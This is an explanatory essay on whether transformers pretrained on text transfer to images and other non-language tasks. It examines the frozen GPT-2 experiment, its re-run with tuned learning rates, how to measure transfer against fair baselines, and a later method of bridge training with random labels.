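# Whether Skill in One Domain Transfers to Others: Text-Trained Transformers Applied to Images and Mathematics

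## The question, and the terms needed to follow the evidence

Transfer, in machine learning, is a change in performance on one task that comes from training on another. Researchers have long relied on it within a single type of data. They train a language model on a large body of text and then adapt it to a narrower text task, or do the same with photographs. They began asking more recently whether transfer also works across types of data, such as from text to pictures, and much of the discussion goes back to one experiment. In *Pretrained Transformers As Universal Computation Engines*, Lu, Abbeel and colleagues (2021) took GPT-2, a language model trained only to predict the next word of a text. They kept more than 99.9 percent of its internal numbers fixed and trained the rest on pictures cut into small squares. The smallest version sorted the pictures into ten classes with 68 percent accuracy,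 compared with 10 percent for guessing.

Rohin Shah, a DeepMind researcher who reviewed the paper in his Alignment Newsletter, called it surprising that this worked, but admitted that he could have argued for either result beforehand. Training on any realistic data might produce slightly better patterns of processing, which a few well-chosen adjustments could put to use. But processing suited to language might also discard most of what matters in a picture, and a thin new input stage could not recover it.

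Conclusions drawn from the experiment vary widely in scope. Lu and colleagues suggested that the middle of a language model may be fit for "universal computation", a phrase they used narrowly to mean the ability to learn useful representations for prediction across diverse types of data. The education company DeepLearning.AI, in *Transformers Are Smarter Than You Think*, inferred that similar information structures pervade the world. In a LessWrong forum post marked as speculative, Numendil took this paper and others to show that transformers trained on natural language generalize better than expected. A slightly broader claim is that a machine with superhuman skill in one field would soon have it in others. How well the experiment supports these claims depends on what it compared, and readers need a few terms to understand that comparison.

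### How a transformer processes a sequence

A neural network is a long series of simple arithmetic operations, arranged in layers, whose output depends on a large set of adjustable numbers called weights. During training, an algorithm repeatedly measures the network's errors on examples and shifts the weights slightly to reduce those errors. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a survey by more than 100 experts, gives the usual account of a network trained on images, in which the first layers may detect edges and basic shapes, and deeper layers combine these into faces or objects. GPT-2 was trained on text, which did not require it to detect edges.

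Most leading general-purpose models use a design called the transformer, which works on a sequence of tokens. In text, a token is a word or a piece of one. The network turns each token into a vector, which is a list of numbers, and adds a position embedding, a learned vector for the token's position in the sequence. The vectors then pass through a stack of blocks, each with an attention layer followed by a feedforward layer. The smallest GPT-2 has twelve blocks and uses vectors of 768 numbers.

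The attention layer moves information between tokens. From each token's vector it computes three further vectors, a query, a key and a value. To update token *i*, it multiplies that token's query with the key of every token *j*, turns the results into shares that add up to one, and takes the average of the values in those shares:

yᵢ = Σⱼ sᵢⱼ vⱼ, where sᵢⱼ = exp(qᵢ·kⱼ / √d) / Σₘ exp(qᵢ·kₘ / √d)

Here *d* is the length of the query vector. In GPT-2 the sums run only over the token itself and those before it, because the model predicts the next token. In "the dog that chased the cats was tired", it would help if "dog" had a large share in the vector for "was". The weights in an attention layer are the matrices that produce queries, keys and values. The shares are not weights, because the layer computes them again for each input. A layer with fixed weights can therefore still connect different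 tokens in different inputs.

The feedforward layer works on one token at a time. It expands that token's vector to four times its length, applies a simple nonlinear function and shrinks it back. A layer norm comes before each of the two layers. It brings the numbers in a vector to a standard scale, then stretches and shifts them by learned amounts.

Developers usually train such a network in stages. The first and longest is pretraining. For GPT-2, this meant predicting each token in a large collection of text from the tokens before it. The *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI (Interim Report)* (2024) describes the aim of pretraining as building general background knowledge into a model, and states that pretraining current general-purpose models takes weeks or months on thousands of specialised chips. Fine-tuning is any further training of the pretrained model on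 a smaller dataset for a particular purpose. Researchers can let it change every weight, or they can freeze some, keeping them at their pretrained values while the rest adapt. Training from scratch skips pretraining and starts from random weights.

*Debunk the Myth of SFT Generalization* (2025) divides the fine-tuning of language models into two main forms, supervised fine-tuning (SFT) and reinforcement learning (RL). SFT trains a model to imitate worked solutions written by people or other models. The model's prediction at each token counts as right only if it matches the solution. RL has the model produce its own attempts and makes the ones that earn a reward more likely in future. Nobody supplies the correct steps. *Transfer Learning for Reinforcement Learning Domains* (Taylor and Stone, 2009) gives the example of a program that learns a game from being told whether it won or lost.

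### From a picture to a sequence

A transformer needs a sequence, and a picture is a grid. Dosovitskiy, Beyer and colleagues (2020), in *An Image is Worth 16x16 Words*, dealt with this by cutting the grid into square patches and treating each patch as a token. A picture *H* pixels high and *W* pixels wide, cut into patches *P* pixels on a side, gives

N = HW / P²

tokens. For a picture of 32 by 32 pixels and patches of 4 by 4, that is 1,024 / 16 = 64. A patch in shades of grey holds 16 numbers, one per pixel, and a colour patch holds 48, since each pixel then has a value for red, green and blue. An input layer, which is a single matrix of weights, converts those numbers into a vector of the length the transformer expects. The recipe has lasted: *TextTeacher* (2026) still uses it for colour images.

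One could also make every pixel a token, but the amount of computation rises steeply because attention compares tokens in pairs. 64 patches form 4,096 pairs, while 1,024 single pixels form over a million.

Converting the image into a sequence discards its two-dimensional layout. If each row has eight patches, patch 9 is directly below patch 1 in the image but eight places after it in the sequence. Dosovitskiy and colleagues note that their position embeddings contain no information about two-dimensional position when training begins, so the network has to learn which patches are neighbours. A network trained on text also starts with position embeddings, but they reflect the one-dimensional order of words.

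An output layer turns a vector into one score per class. Lu and colleagues apply it to the last token's vector, which is the only one that can draw on all 64 patches because GPT-2's attention only runs backwards. Their set-up, the frozen pretrained transformer, trains the input layer, the output layer, the layer norms and the position embeddings, and freezes the attention and feedforward layers. Since the input layer handles one patch at a time and the output layer reads one vector, any comparison between the top and bottom of a picture has to go through attention weights learned from text. If the trainable parts could compare patches themselves, we could learn little about the frozen parts from good accuracy.

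### Transfer as a difference between two scores

A high score on pictures does not by itself show that training on text helped. For that one needs to know what the score would have been without the text. Wang, Dai and colleagues (2018), in *Characterizing and Avoiding Negative Transfer*, build this into a definition. Take a training procedure *A*, a source (the text) and a target (the labelled pictures). Then, in terms of accuracy,

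transfer = score of A(source, target) − score of A(nothing, target)

Wang and colleagues write the difference using expected error instead of accuracy, which reverses the sign. When the difference in accuracy is below zero, the source has lowered accuracy, and the transfer is called negative.

Suppose a network pretrained on text and then trained on a set of pictures reaches 70 percent accuracy, while the same network trained from scratch on those pictures reaches 60. Transfer appears to be +10 points. Now suppose a colleague finds that training changed the weights in steps that were too large for a network with random weights, repeats the from-scratch run with smaller steps, and gets 73 percent. The text-trained network has not changed, but transfer is now −3 points because the original baseline was badly trained.

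This is a real risk because transformers can be hard to train from scratch on small datasets. *Never Train from Scratch* (Amos, Berant and Gupta, 2023) gives an example from a set of six tasks with long sequences. The reported average for a standard transformer trained from scratch was about 54 percent. Transformers of comparable size averaged about 81 percent when they were first trained to predict hidden parts of each task's own training data, with no outside data. Someone who pretrained on text and compared the result with the 54 percent figure might have credited the text with a gain that the task's own data could supply.

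"All else equal" also needs clarification. Wang and colleagues require the same procedure on both sides, since otherwise a difference in method could be mistaken for an effect of the source data. But the same settings may suit pretrained weights and not random ones, as in the example above, so a fair test has to tune both sides with equal care. A frozen network also has two natural baselines. The first is a network with the same parts frozen at random values, which differs from the text-trained one only in the values of its frozen weights. The second is a network trained from scratch in full. Comparing against it changes both the starting weights and the procedure, so the comparison cannot isolate the effect of text, but it is useful to anyone deciding which method to use.

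Any measure of transfer also depends on the amount of target data. When there are very few labelled images, the baseline does little better than guessing, so almost any source will look useful. The baseline is strong when labelled images are plentiful, and Wang and colleagues point out that even a source slightly different from the target can then reduce performance.

### Three claims that often run together

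People who say that skill "transfers" may have any of three things in mind.

In the strongest form of transfer, the same weights already perform the new task without any training on it. Taylor and Stone use the term "jumpstart" for better performance than an untrained learner's before any learning on the new task.

A weaker claim is that the model learns the new task faster, from fewer examples, or to a higher final level. Taylor and Stone measure speed as the time a learner needs to reach a set threshold. They measure it separately from final performance because two learners can end at the same level after very different amounts of practice. They also note that a comparison can include the time spent on source training or leave it out. Most comparisons with GPT-2 leave it out, which is reasonable for someone who downloads the model but less so for someone who wants to know whether training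 on text is an efficient way to learn vision tasks.

The 2021 experiment mainly concerns this weaker claim. GPT-2 as released cannot take in image patches, and it classified images only after training on labelled ones. In a popular account of the work under the same title, Lu, Grover and colleagues (2021) do describe using the attention layers on new data "in zero shot", meaning without training them on it. This is accurate for the attention weights but not for the whole system.

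The third claim is that models that are good at one thing tend to be good at others. This can be true without any transfer, because a developer with more data and computing power will probably build a model that is better at both mathematics and law. Showing transfer would require training the same model with and without the mathematics, then testing both versions on law.

### A new type of data or a new subject

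Text, images and sound are modalities, or types of data. A domain is a field of tasks, such as mathematics, coding or image classification, and two domains may share a modality. Luo and Shen (2026) make a similar distinction in *Language-Pretraining-Induced Bias*. They treat going from natural photographs to cartoons as a shift within one modality, and going from language to vision as a shift between modalities, which they consider much harder. They report that many researchers had assumed language models were unsuitable for visual tasks because the weights of language and vision networks differ so much.

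Transfer from mathematics to law does not involve a new type of input. Both subjects arrive as text through the same input layer, and they share much of their vocabulary and habits such as arguing from premises to a conclusion. *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?* (2025) investigates this kind of transfer, from mathematics to coding, science questions and ordinary conversation. Evidence of it would not imply that training on text helps with images, or vice versa. The claim about superhuman skill requires something closer to the first kind, in which intensive training on mathematics makes a model better at law.

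The two changes also differ in how easy they are to measure. GPT-2's pretraining data contained no images, so the source and target domains don't overlap. A large collection of internet text contains both mathematics and law, so a model pretrained on it has already been trained on both. Researchers who study transfer between subjects therefore tend to train a pretrained model further in one subject and look for changes in the others. They measure the effect of this additional training, beyond any transfer between the subjects that already occurred during pretraining.

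## The frozen GPT-2 experiment and its re-run

Text is plentiful but labelled pictures and proteins are scarce, so Lu and colleagues asked whether attention layers trained on text could pick out useful patterns in any kind of sequence. Their results, published in March 2021, suggested that these layers could. On seven tasks unrelated to language, a nearly frozen GPT-2 scored about as well as transformers trained from scratch. That July, *Don't Sweep your Learning Rate under the Rug* (Rothermel, Li and colleagues, 2021) repeated four of the tasks with more careful training. On all four, the frozen model scored worse than transformers trained from scratch, although text-trained weights still did better than random ones in most comparisons.

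### The parts that training changed

The smallest GPT-2 has about 124 million weights, and Lu and colleagues trained four small parts of it. The number of weights trained for CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs, is as follows.

| Part | Calculation | Weights |
|---|---|---|
| Input layer | 16 × 768 + 768 | 13,056 |
| Position embeddings | 64 × 768 | 49,152 |
| Layer norms | 4 × 768 × 12 | 36,864 |
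| Output layer | 768 × 10 | 7,680 |
| Total | | 106,752 |

The added 768 in the first row is an offset for each number that the input layer produces. In the third row, 4 × 768 covers the stretching factors and shifts of a block's two layer norms. The total is 0.086 percent of the model. (The paper has swapped digits in two of these products, 36,684 for the layer norms and 49,512 for the position embeddings.)

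This count is for grey patches, but the photographs are in colour. The released code, *universal-computation* (2021), passes all 48 colour values of a patch to the input layer, which brings the total to about 131,000 weights, or 0.11 percent. The difference hardly matters for the argument, because the roughly 85 million weights in the attention and feedforward layers kept the values they had after training on text. Most of GPT-2's other weights are its word vectors, which the new input layer bypasses.

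Training the parts around a frozen attention layer changes the vectors it receives, and so the shares it computes. In one of the seven tasks, for example, the model is given two strings of five bits, one bit per token, and has to mark the positions where they differ (XOR). After training, the first attention layer gave large shares to the two bits that each answer depended on, although its own weights had not changed. The trained input layer and position embeddings had in effect learned to produce vectors that led the layer to do this. The same method worked for strings of 256 bits.

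### Seven tasks without language

The other bit task tests memory. The model receives five strings of 1,000 bits each, then one of them again with about half its bits hidden, and has to recover the hidden bits.

ListOps tests whether a model can follow nested instructions. In [MAX 4 3 [MIN 2 3] 1 0], for example, the inner operation gives 2, so the answer is the largest of 4, 3, 2, 1 and 0, which is 4. Real examples are hundreds of symbols long, and the answer is always a single digit.

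Three tasks use pictures. MNIST consists of handwritten digits and is easy enough that a linear classifier on the raw pixels labels about 92 percent of them correctly. CIFAR-10 has 50,000 training photographs, 32 pixels on a side, in ten classes such as ships and frogs. Lu and colleagues cut each photograph into 64 patches.

CIFAR-10 LRA uses the same photographs and is part of the Long Range Arena, a benchmark of tasks with long sequences. The pictures are converted to greyscale and each pixel becomes a token, so the model receives 1,024 tokens that each hold one brightness value. An input layer can learn to respond to an edge inside a 4 by 4 patch, but a single pixel contains no edge, so the model can learn about shapes only by combining tokens, which only attention can do. This makes CIFAR-10 LRA the most demanding of the three image tasks for testing whether attention learned from text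 is useful for pictures.

In the last task, the model classifies a protein into one of 1,195 fold types based on its amino acid sequence. The test proteins come from evolutionary groups absent from the training data.

### The headline comparison

Lu and colleagues compared the frozen model with a transformer and an LSTM, both trained from scratch. An LSTM is an older kind of network that reads one token at a time and keeps a running summary of what it has read. The scores are test accuracies in percent.

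| | Bit memory | Bit XOR | ListOps | MNIST | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-10 LRA | Protein folds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frozen, text-trained | 100 | 100 | 38.4 | 98.0 | 72.1 | 38.6 | 12.7 |
| Transformer from scratch | 100 | 100 | 38 | 99.1 | 70.3 | 42 | 9 |
| LSTM from scratch | 60.9 | 50.1 | 17.1 | 99.5 | 73.6 | 11.7 | 12 |

Lu and colleagues concluded that the frozen model performed comparably to a fully trained one on all seven tasks. In their account for general readers, they wrote that it could "match or improve" on a transformer trained fully from scratch.

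The CIFAR-10 column compares models of very different sizes. The 72.1 percent comes from the 36-layer version of GPT-2, with 774 million weights, and the 70.3 percent from a three-layer transformer trained from scratch. The 12-layer frozen model, which produced the other scores in its row, reached 68.2 percent on CIFAR-10, about two points below the three-layer transformer. Lu and colleagues disclosed this. They had found that training a 12-layer transformer from scratch on such small datasets was often unstable, so they chose a depth that worked.

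Three other baselines came from earlier publications. Those for ListOps and CIFAR-10 LRA were 3-layer transformers whose developers had searched widely for good settings, and the protein baseline was a narrower 12-layer network. Borrowing well-tuned baselines is fair, and may even have put the frozen model at a disadvantage on those tasks. But it meant that on most tasks nobody had compared the frozen GPT-2 with the same network trained in full with suitable settings.

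The LSTM, an older design, beat both transformers on MNIST and CIFAR-10, so 72 percent was not an impressive result for photographs of this kind. The LSTM failed on ListOps and on the pixel-by-pixel pictures, where the sequences are long.

### How much of the score came from text

None of these baselines isolates the effect of training on text, so Lu and colleagues ran the 12-layer model with other values in the frozen layers, training the same small parts each time. The columns show where the frozen weights came from.

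| Task | Trained on text | Random | Random, matched statistics | Trained on bit memory | Trained on images |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bit memory | 100 | 75.8 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Bit XOR | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| ListOps | 38.4 | 34.3 | 37.4 | 35.4 | 37.4 |
| MNIST | 98.0 | 91.7 | 97.2 | 97.8 | 97.8 |
| CIFAR-10 | 68.2 | 61.7 | 56.5 | 62.6 | 72.5 |
| CIFAR-10 LRA | 38.6 | 36.1 | 33.1 | 36.7 | 43.0 |
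| Protein folds | 12.7 | 9.3 | 11.0 | 7.8 | 7.5 |

A network with random frozen weights classified 61.7 percent of the photographs correctly, and one trained on text scored 6.5 points higher. Shah observed in the Alignment Newsletter that, apart from the bit memory task, the gains over random weights were only a few points. He suspected that much of the result came from the transformer design.

Random weights can do this well because random attention still blends information from all the patches, and the trained layers can learn to use the blend. Lu and colleagues measured how much each trainable part contributed on CIFAR-10. With a random body, training only the output layer gave 20 percent accuracy. Also training the layer norms raised this to 46 percent, adding the input layer raised it to 56, and adding the position embeddings raised it to 62. With the text-trained body, the same stages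 gave 25, 54, 60 and 68 percent. When they left only the layer norms out of training, the text-trained model scored 61.5 percent, about the same as a random model with trained layer norms. On this task, training some 37,000 layer-norm parameters improved accuracy about as much as pretraining the whole network on text.

Frozen LSTMs give an idea of how much the transformer's design contributes. A random 3-layer LSTM reached 34.4 percent on CIFAR-10, and a 12-layer version with position embeddings and transformer-style shortcuts around each layer reached 43.5 percent. The random transformer reached 61.7 percent. Its 18-point lead over the better LSTM is almost three times the gain from training on text.

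The control with matched statistics is less well known, but as a sceptic I find it the hardest to reconcile with the idea of universal computation.

For each layer, Lu and colleagues computed the mean and spread of the text-trained weights, then drew new random weights with the same mean and spread. This kept the overall scale of the weights but destroyed the learned relationships between them. The new weights recovered the whole advantage of text pretraining over ordinary random weights on bit memory, 3.1 of 4.1 points on ListOps, 5.5 of 6.3 on MNIST, and half of the advantage on proteins. Much of the apparent transfer on those tasks may therefore have come from better-scaled starting weights. On the two CIFAR-10 tasks, however, the new weights did worse than ordinary random weights, by 5.2 points with patches and 3.0 with pixels. Lu and colleagues concluded that a simple change of starting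 values could not replace pretraining, which holds for CIFAR-10 but is doubtful for the other tasks. Later work on random and synthetic pretraining explores this question in much more depth.

As one would expect, pretraining on images beat pretraining on text by 4.3 points on CIFAR-10 and 4.4 on its pixel version. On proteins, image pretraining scored below random weights. Lu and colleagues suggested that proteins resemble language because both consist of discrete units with a kind of grammar. That is possible, but each score comes from a single run, and all the protein scores lie between 7.5 and 12.7 percent.

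Text pretraining did not help in every transformer either. When Lu and colleagues replaced GPT-2 with other text-trained models, BERT did about as well as GPT-2 on both tasks they tried, CIFAR-10 and ListOps. T5 and Longformer came within four points of GPT-2 on CIFAR-10 but scored only 15.4 and 17.0 percent on ListOps, about half the score of a GPT-2 with random weights.

On CIFAR-10, the frozen text-trained model's accuracy rose with size, from 68.2 percent with 12 layers to 69.8 with 24 and 72.1 with 36. Lu and colleagues expected the trend to continue with still larger models. But randomly initialized models of the same sizes also improved, scoring 61.7, 64.0 and 65.7 percent. Training on text therefore added 6.5, 5.8 and 6.4 points, a gain that did not grow with model size.

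Learning speed varied more. The text-trained model needed about 500 training steps to learn bit XOR, while the randomly initialized one needed 20,000. The text-trained model learned four times as fast on bit memory and MNIST, three times as fast on ListOps, and twice as fast on CIFAR-10 LRA. It was no faster on ordinary CIFAR-10 or on proteins.

The best evidence that text had taught the attention layers something specific comes from varying the network's depth. Lu and colleagues kept only the first few layers and trained just the layer norms and the output layer on ListOps. With two layers, the text-trained network scored 36 percent and the randomly initialized one scored 16 percent. With six layers, the text-trained network scored 38 percent and the random one 35 percent. The random network needed more attention layers to bring the relevant tokens together. When they trained only the output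 layer, the random network stayed at 17 percent even with 24 layers, while the text-trained one reached 33 percent with six.

Researchers still compare pretrained layers with random frozen ones. *Borrowed Geometry* (2026) did this with layers from Gemma 4 31B, a far larger model than GPT-2, and the pretrained layers again did better.

### One learning rate for every network

The learning rate sets how far training moves the weights at each step. Lu and colleagues used 0.001, a common default, for every transformer they trained themselves, except on the protein task, where they used 0.0001.

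When Lu and colleagues unfroze the whole 12-layer text-trained model and trained it on CIFAR-10, accuracy fell from 68.2 to 32.9 percent. When they unfroze only the feedforward layers, it rose from 68.2 to 76.6 percent, and unfreezing the last attention layer as well brought it to 80.0. Freezing evidently reduced accuracy on this task. Something also went wrong when they trained all the attention layers, and they acknowledged that keeping the same training settings was not ideal.

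A rough calculation suggests why. Both groups trained with Adam, an algorithm that at first moves each weight by about the learning rate, whatever the weight's size. Random GPT-2 weights have a typical size of 0.02, so a step of 0.001 changes such a weight by a twentieth, and full training does this to about 85 million weights at once. The stretching factors in a new network's layer norms start at 1, so the same step changes them by only a thousandth. A learning rate that works for the small trainable parts can therefore be far too high for the whole network.

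Rothermel and colleagues tested this by training the 12-layer GPT-2 under four conditions, starting from either text-trained or random weights and either freezing the body or letting it change. For each condition and task, they tried learning rates from 0.000001 to 0.01 and ran the experiment with three random seeds, which determine things like the random starting weights. They also set aside part of the training data as a validation set (10,000 pictures for CIFAR-10) and used it to choose the learning rate and when to stop training, so the test data did not influence those choices. The original code had no validation set.

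On CIFAR-10 LRA, the original learning rate of 0.001 was just below the point where the unfrozen networks collapse. Any lower rate in the sweep would have reversed the ranking of frozen and unfrozen models. On ListOps, each rate tested between 0.00001 and 0.001 put the four conditions in a different order. An experimenter who fixed one rate in advance could have reached almost any conclusion about which method was best.

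The re-run left out the two bit tasks, which the transformers had already solved, and the protein task, which the released code did not yet support.

The ListOps data was also faulty. The examples are between 500 and 2,000 tokens long, but the software that prepared them cut every one off at 512. It also dropped the closing brackets, because it kept only letters and digits. For example, the answer to [MIN 5 6 [MAX 7 8] 1] is 1, but without closing brackets the final 1 could belong to the inner list, making the answer 5. Many of the original problems were therefore impossible to solve from what the model received, and scores in the thirties must partly reflect educated guessing. Rothermel and colleagues restored the brackets and extended the model to 2,000 positions.

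### What the re-run found

The table gives mean test accuracy in percent over three seeds, with the standard error.

| | ListOps | MNIST | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-10 LRA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frozen, random | 38.9 ± 0.3 | 98.0 ± 0.0 | 61.8 ± 0.2 | 44.2 ± 0.3 |
| Frozen, text-trained | 46.1 ± 0.3 | 98.5 ± 0.1 | 66.3 ± 0.0 | 54.7 ± 1.4 |
| Fully trained, from random | 57.6 ± 0.8 | 98.7 ± 0.0 | 77.8 ± 0.2 | 62.0 ± 0.7 |
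| Fully trained, from text | 56.3 ± 0.9 | 99.0 ± 0.0 | 77.7 ± 0.1 | 67.8 ± 0.3 |

The re-run contradicted the claim that a frozen language model matches full training. Training the same network from scratch beat the frozen text-trained model by 11.5 points on ListOps, 11.5 on CIFAR-10, 7.3 on CIFAR-10 LRA and 0.2 on MNIST. The re-run also contradicted the finding that unfreezing the whole body does harm. Full training from text-trained weights gave 32.9 percent on CIFAR-10 in the original experiment but 77.7 percent with a suitable learning rate. Training a deep network from scratch on these small datasets also proved practical, as twelve layers reached 77.8 percent, compared with 70.3 percent for the original 3-layer baseline.

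The effect of training on text is the text-trained row minus the random row, calculated separately for the frozen networks and the fully trained ones. The original experiment allows only the frozen comparison.

| Gain from text, in points | ListOps | MNIST | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-10 LRA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original, frozen | 4.1 | 6.3 | 6.5 | 2.5 |
| Re-run, frozen | 7.2 | 0.5 | 4.5 | 10.5 |
| Re-run, fully trained | −1.3 | 0.3 | −0.1 | 5.8 |

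With a frozen body, text-trained weights beat random ones on all four tasks, as in the original, but the sizes of the gains changed a great deal. On MNIST the random network improved from 91.7 to 98.0 percent, leaving almost no room for text training to help, so most of the original gain there was probably due to an unsuitable learning rate. On CIFAR-10 LRA both networks improved, but the text-trained one improved twice as much, from 38.6 to 54.7 percent, so poor tuning had hidden some of the transfer. The change on ListOps is harder to interpret because the data changed as well.

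Full training reduces the gain from text on every task. This makes sense if a network can learn most of what text training would have provided once all its weights can change. On CIFAR-10 the remaining difference is 0.1 points, and on ListOps the deficit of 1.3 points is about as large as its uncertainty. Only CIFAR-10 LRA shows a large benefit. Rothermel and colleagues report this benefit as 4.8 points in their text, but the scores in their table, 67.8 and 62.0, differ by 5.8, and their appendix gives the same two scores.

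They left open which features of a task make pretraining on text useful. Sequence length alone cannot explain it, since ListOps has longer sequences than CIFAR-10 LRA but gained nothing from text once the whole network was trained. At the end of training on CIFAR-10 LRA, the network that started from text-trained weights classified 91.0 percent of its training pictures correctly, compared with 74.1 percent for the one that started from random weights. The text-trained weights seem to have made the pixel sequences easier to fit, though the other network might have partly caught up if it had trained for more than 300,000 steps.

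Pretraining on text also shortened training in some cases where it did not raise the final score. Rothermel and colleagues counted the steps each fully trained network needed to equal the best result of the frozen text-trained model. On CIFAR-10 it took 43,000 steps from text-trained weights and 70,000 from random ones. On CIFAR-10 LRA it took 53,000 and 180,000, and on MNIST 46,000 and 110,000. ListOps took longer from text-trained weights, with 190,000 steps against 100,000 from random ones. The frozen text-trained model itself took 380,000 steps on CIFAR-10, so freezing was slower, at least in steps, as well as less accurate. The frozen random network did not match the frozen text-trained model's best result on any task.

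The frozen models did badly mostly because they weren't flexible enough. On CIFAR-10, the frozen text-trained model scored 67.8 percent on the training pictures and 65.5 percent on the test pictures, so it could not fit even the examples it had seen. The fully trained version reached 98.7 percent on the training pictures. Lu and colleagues had noticed the same pattern and saw it as a reason to try bigger frozen models. Rothermel and colleagues found that going from 6 to 12 layers helped the frozen text-trained model on both CIFAR-10 tasks, but it also helped the fully trained one.

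### Later versions of the original paper

Lu and colleagues revised their paper on 30 June 2021, before the re-run appeared. They added the test of depth, a fuller analysis of LSTMs and the results on unfreezing parts of the model. They also made the abstract more cautious. In March they had written that pretraining on language "improves performance and compute efficiency" on other kinds of task, and they changed "improves" to "can improve".

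A shorter version, *Frozen Pretrained Transformers as Universal Computation Engines* (Lu, Grover and colleagues, 2022), appeared at the AAAI conference a year later and discloses more about the method. Lu and colleagues state that each accuracy comes from one seed, that they used the default learning rate with minimal tuning, and that they trained their from-scratch transformers at the same rate. They say they froze the model to highlight what it already contained, not to get the best performance, and they recommend training more of the weights in practical applications.

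The 2022 version still makes the central claim that the frozen model performs comparably to full training on all seven tasks. Its opening chart shows the 72 percent from the 36-layer model, and the paper does not cite the re-run. It no longer includes the 32.9 percent result for the fully unfrozen model. Its table of learning speeds covers only four tasks and leaves out the two on which pretraining on text gave no speed-up. Space limits may explain both omissions, but this version alone gives a more favourable picture of freezing than the combined evidence of 2021 supports.

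## Training text-pretrained weights directly on images

In the 2021 re-run, text pretraining gave no gain on CIFAR-10 when all of GPT-2's weights could change. Luo and Shen ran this kind of test on two larger models, GPT-2 medium (355 million weights) and Meta's newer Llama-3.2-1B (over a billion), and found a gain in every comparison. They gave each model a new patch layer, trained the whole network on labelled pictures and compared it with the same network trained from scratch.

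The table gives test accuracy in percent. CIFAR-100 resembles CIFAR-10 but has 100 classes, and ImageNet has about 1.3 million photographs in 1,000 classes.

| | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, from scratch | 86.0 | 58.0 | 66.5 |
| GPT-2, from text | 87.1 | 60.4 | 68.8 |
| Llama, from scratch | 79.7 | 49.3 | 64.0 |
| Llama, from text | 89.4 | 64.7 | 67.7 |

Text pretraining added 1.1 to 2.4 points for GPT-2 and 3.7 to 15.4 points for Llama. Luo and Shen give no error margins for these scores, so chance may account for part of the smaller gains.

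### The weak Llama baseline

Text pretraining helped Llama more than GPT-2, mostly because Llama did worse when trained from scratch. On CIFAR-10, text-trained Llama beat text-trained GPT-2 by 2.3 points, while Llama from scratch did 6.3 points worse than GPT-2 from scratch. The larger gain is therefore weak evidence that a bigger language model transfers better to images.

The from-scratch Llama classified 99.3 percent of its training pictures correctly but failed to generalize to new ones, a common problem when a network with a billion weights sees only 50,000 pictures. Starting from text-trained weights evidently reduced this overfitting. That counts as transfer, but a smaller network or stronger measures against overfitting might have achieved the same without any text. Luo and Shen used one learning rate, 0.001, for all their main experiments. They tried other settings, but the results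 they report from that search concern a different comparison.

Limited computing power meant that Llama trained on ImageNet for only 50 epochs (passes through the data) and GPT-2 for 150, so their scores there are not comparable with each other. In *Frozen Transformers in Language Models Are Effective Visual Encoder Layers* (Pang, Xie and colleagues, 2023), a far smaller ordinary vision transformer trained from scratch on ImageNet reached 75.3 percent after 100 epochs and 80.1 percent after 300. Luo and Shen's text-trained GPT-2 reached only 68.8 percent after 150. Both of their GPT-2 networks were therefore well short of the accuracy possible from training on ImageNet alone, and a gain of 2.3 points might not persist with a better training recipe.

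It is also unclear how much of the gain comes from language. Luo and Shen repeated the experiment with Chronos-T5, a model pretrained on time series (sequences of measurements). With correct labels, it scored higher than the text model on CIFAR-10 (88.2 percent against 87.1) and a 100-class part of ImageNet (79.7 against 76.2), but lower on CIFAR-100 (58.1 against 60.4). Luo and Shen nevertheless concluded that text was the better source. The two models also differ in design, so this comparison cannot isolate the effect of the data either.

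### Training on meaningless labels

Luo and Shen mainly propose adding a stage between text training and image training, which they call bridge training. It requires images but no human labels.

1. Take the text-trained GPT-2 and add the new patch layer.
2. Assign each picture a random class and keep that assignment fixed. One frog may be in class 7 and the next in class 2.
3. Train the network to predict these classes. Since they follow no rule, it can only memorize them.
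4. Discard the random classes and train a small classifier on the network's output vectors, using a set of pictures with correct labels.

It seems odd that the third step could teach anything useful. The explanation starts with how training changes the first layer. Let *x* be the list of pixel values in a patch, *w* one of the layer's weight vectors and *y* the random label. The layer passes on only the product *w·x*, so the gradient, which determines how training changes *w*, is

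∂ℓ/∂w = ℓ′(w·x, y) · x

where ℓ is the loss, a measure of the prediction error, and ℓ′ is its derivative with respect to *w·x*. The gradient is the patch itself multiplied by a number. Each step therefore adds some amount of a patch to the weights or subtracts it. The label influences the amount and the sign, but it does not favour any particular pattern of pixels.

Over many training steps, the weights change most along the patterns in which image patches vary most. Neighbouring pixels in a photograph are usually similar, so patches vary a lot in overall brightness and little in fine checkerboard patterns. The first layer therefore becomes more sensitive to brightness than to checkerboards, even though no label refers to either.

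Luo and Shen state this as a theorem about covariance matrices, which describe how much a set of vectors varies in each direction. Training on random labels gives the weights' covariance matrix the same main directions as the patches' covariance matrix. The proof uses symmetry. Suppose a rotation leaves the distribution of patches unchanged, and the initial weights have no preferred direction. Rotating the patches and weights together does not change *w·x*, so training proceeds in the same way. The trained weights must then have every symmetry that the patches have, so the main directions match. The proof does not determine how much the weights vary along each direction. For that, Luo and Shen rely on a smooth relationship seen in experiments.

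The theorem covers only a randomly initialized first layer. In these experiments, that is the new patch layer, which is randomly initialized whether or not the rest of the network was trained on text. The theorem can therefore explain why bridge training helps a network adapt to images, but not why text-trained weights help further.

Luo and Shen measured both effects with linear probes, which are single-layer classifiers trained on a network's output vectors to test how easily the classes can be separated. They ran the bridge stage on Tiny ImageNet, a set of small photographs in 200 classes, and then probed the network on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100.

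| | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|
| No bridge stage | 62.7 | 35.0 |
| Bridge stage from random weights | 74.2 | 49.1 |
| Bridge stage from text-trained weights | 82.3 | 56.3 |

They emphasize the total gains of 19.6 and 21.3 points. Only the last two rows isolate the effect of text, which is 8.1 points on CIFAR-10 and 7.2 on CIFAR-100.

Bridge training is still a poor substitute for established ways of learning from unlabelled pictures. In a comparison with equal training budgets, it reached 33.4 percent on CIFAR-100, compared with 32.2 percent for a network trained to recognize how a picture had been rotated. DINO, a method developed for images, reached 62.2 percent with a different network and training recipe.

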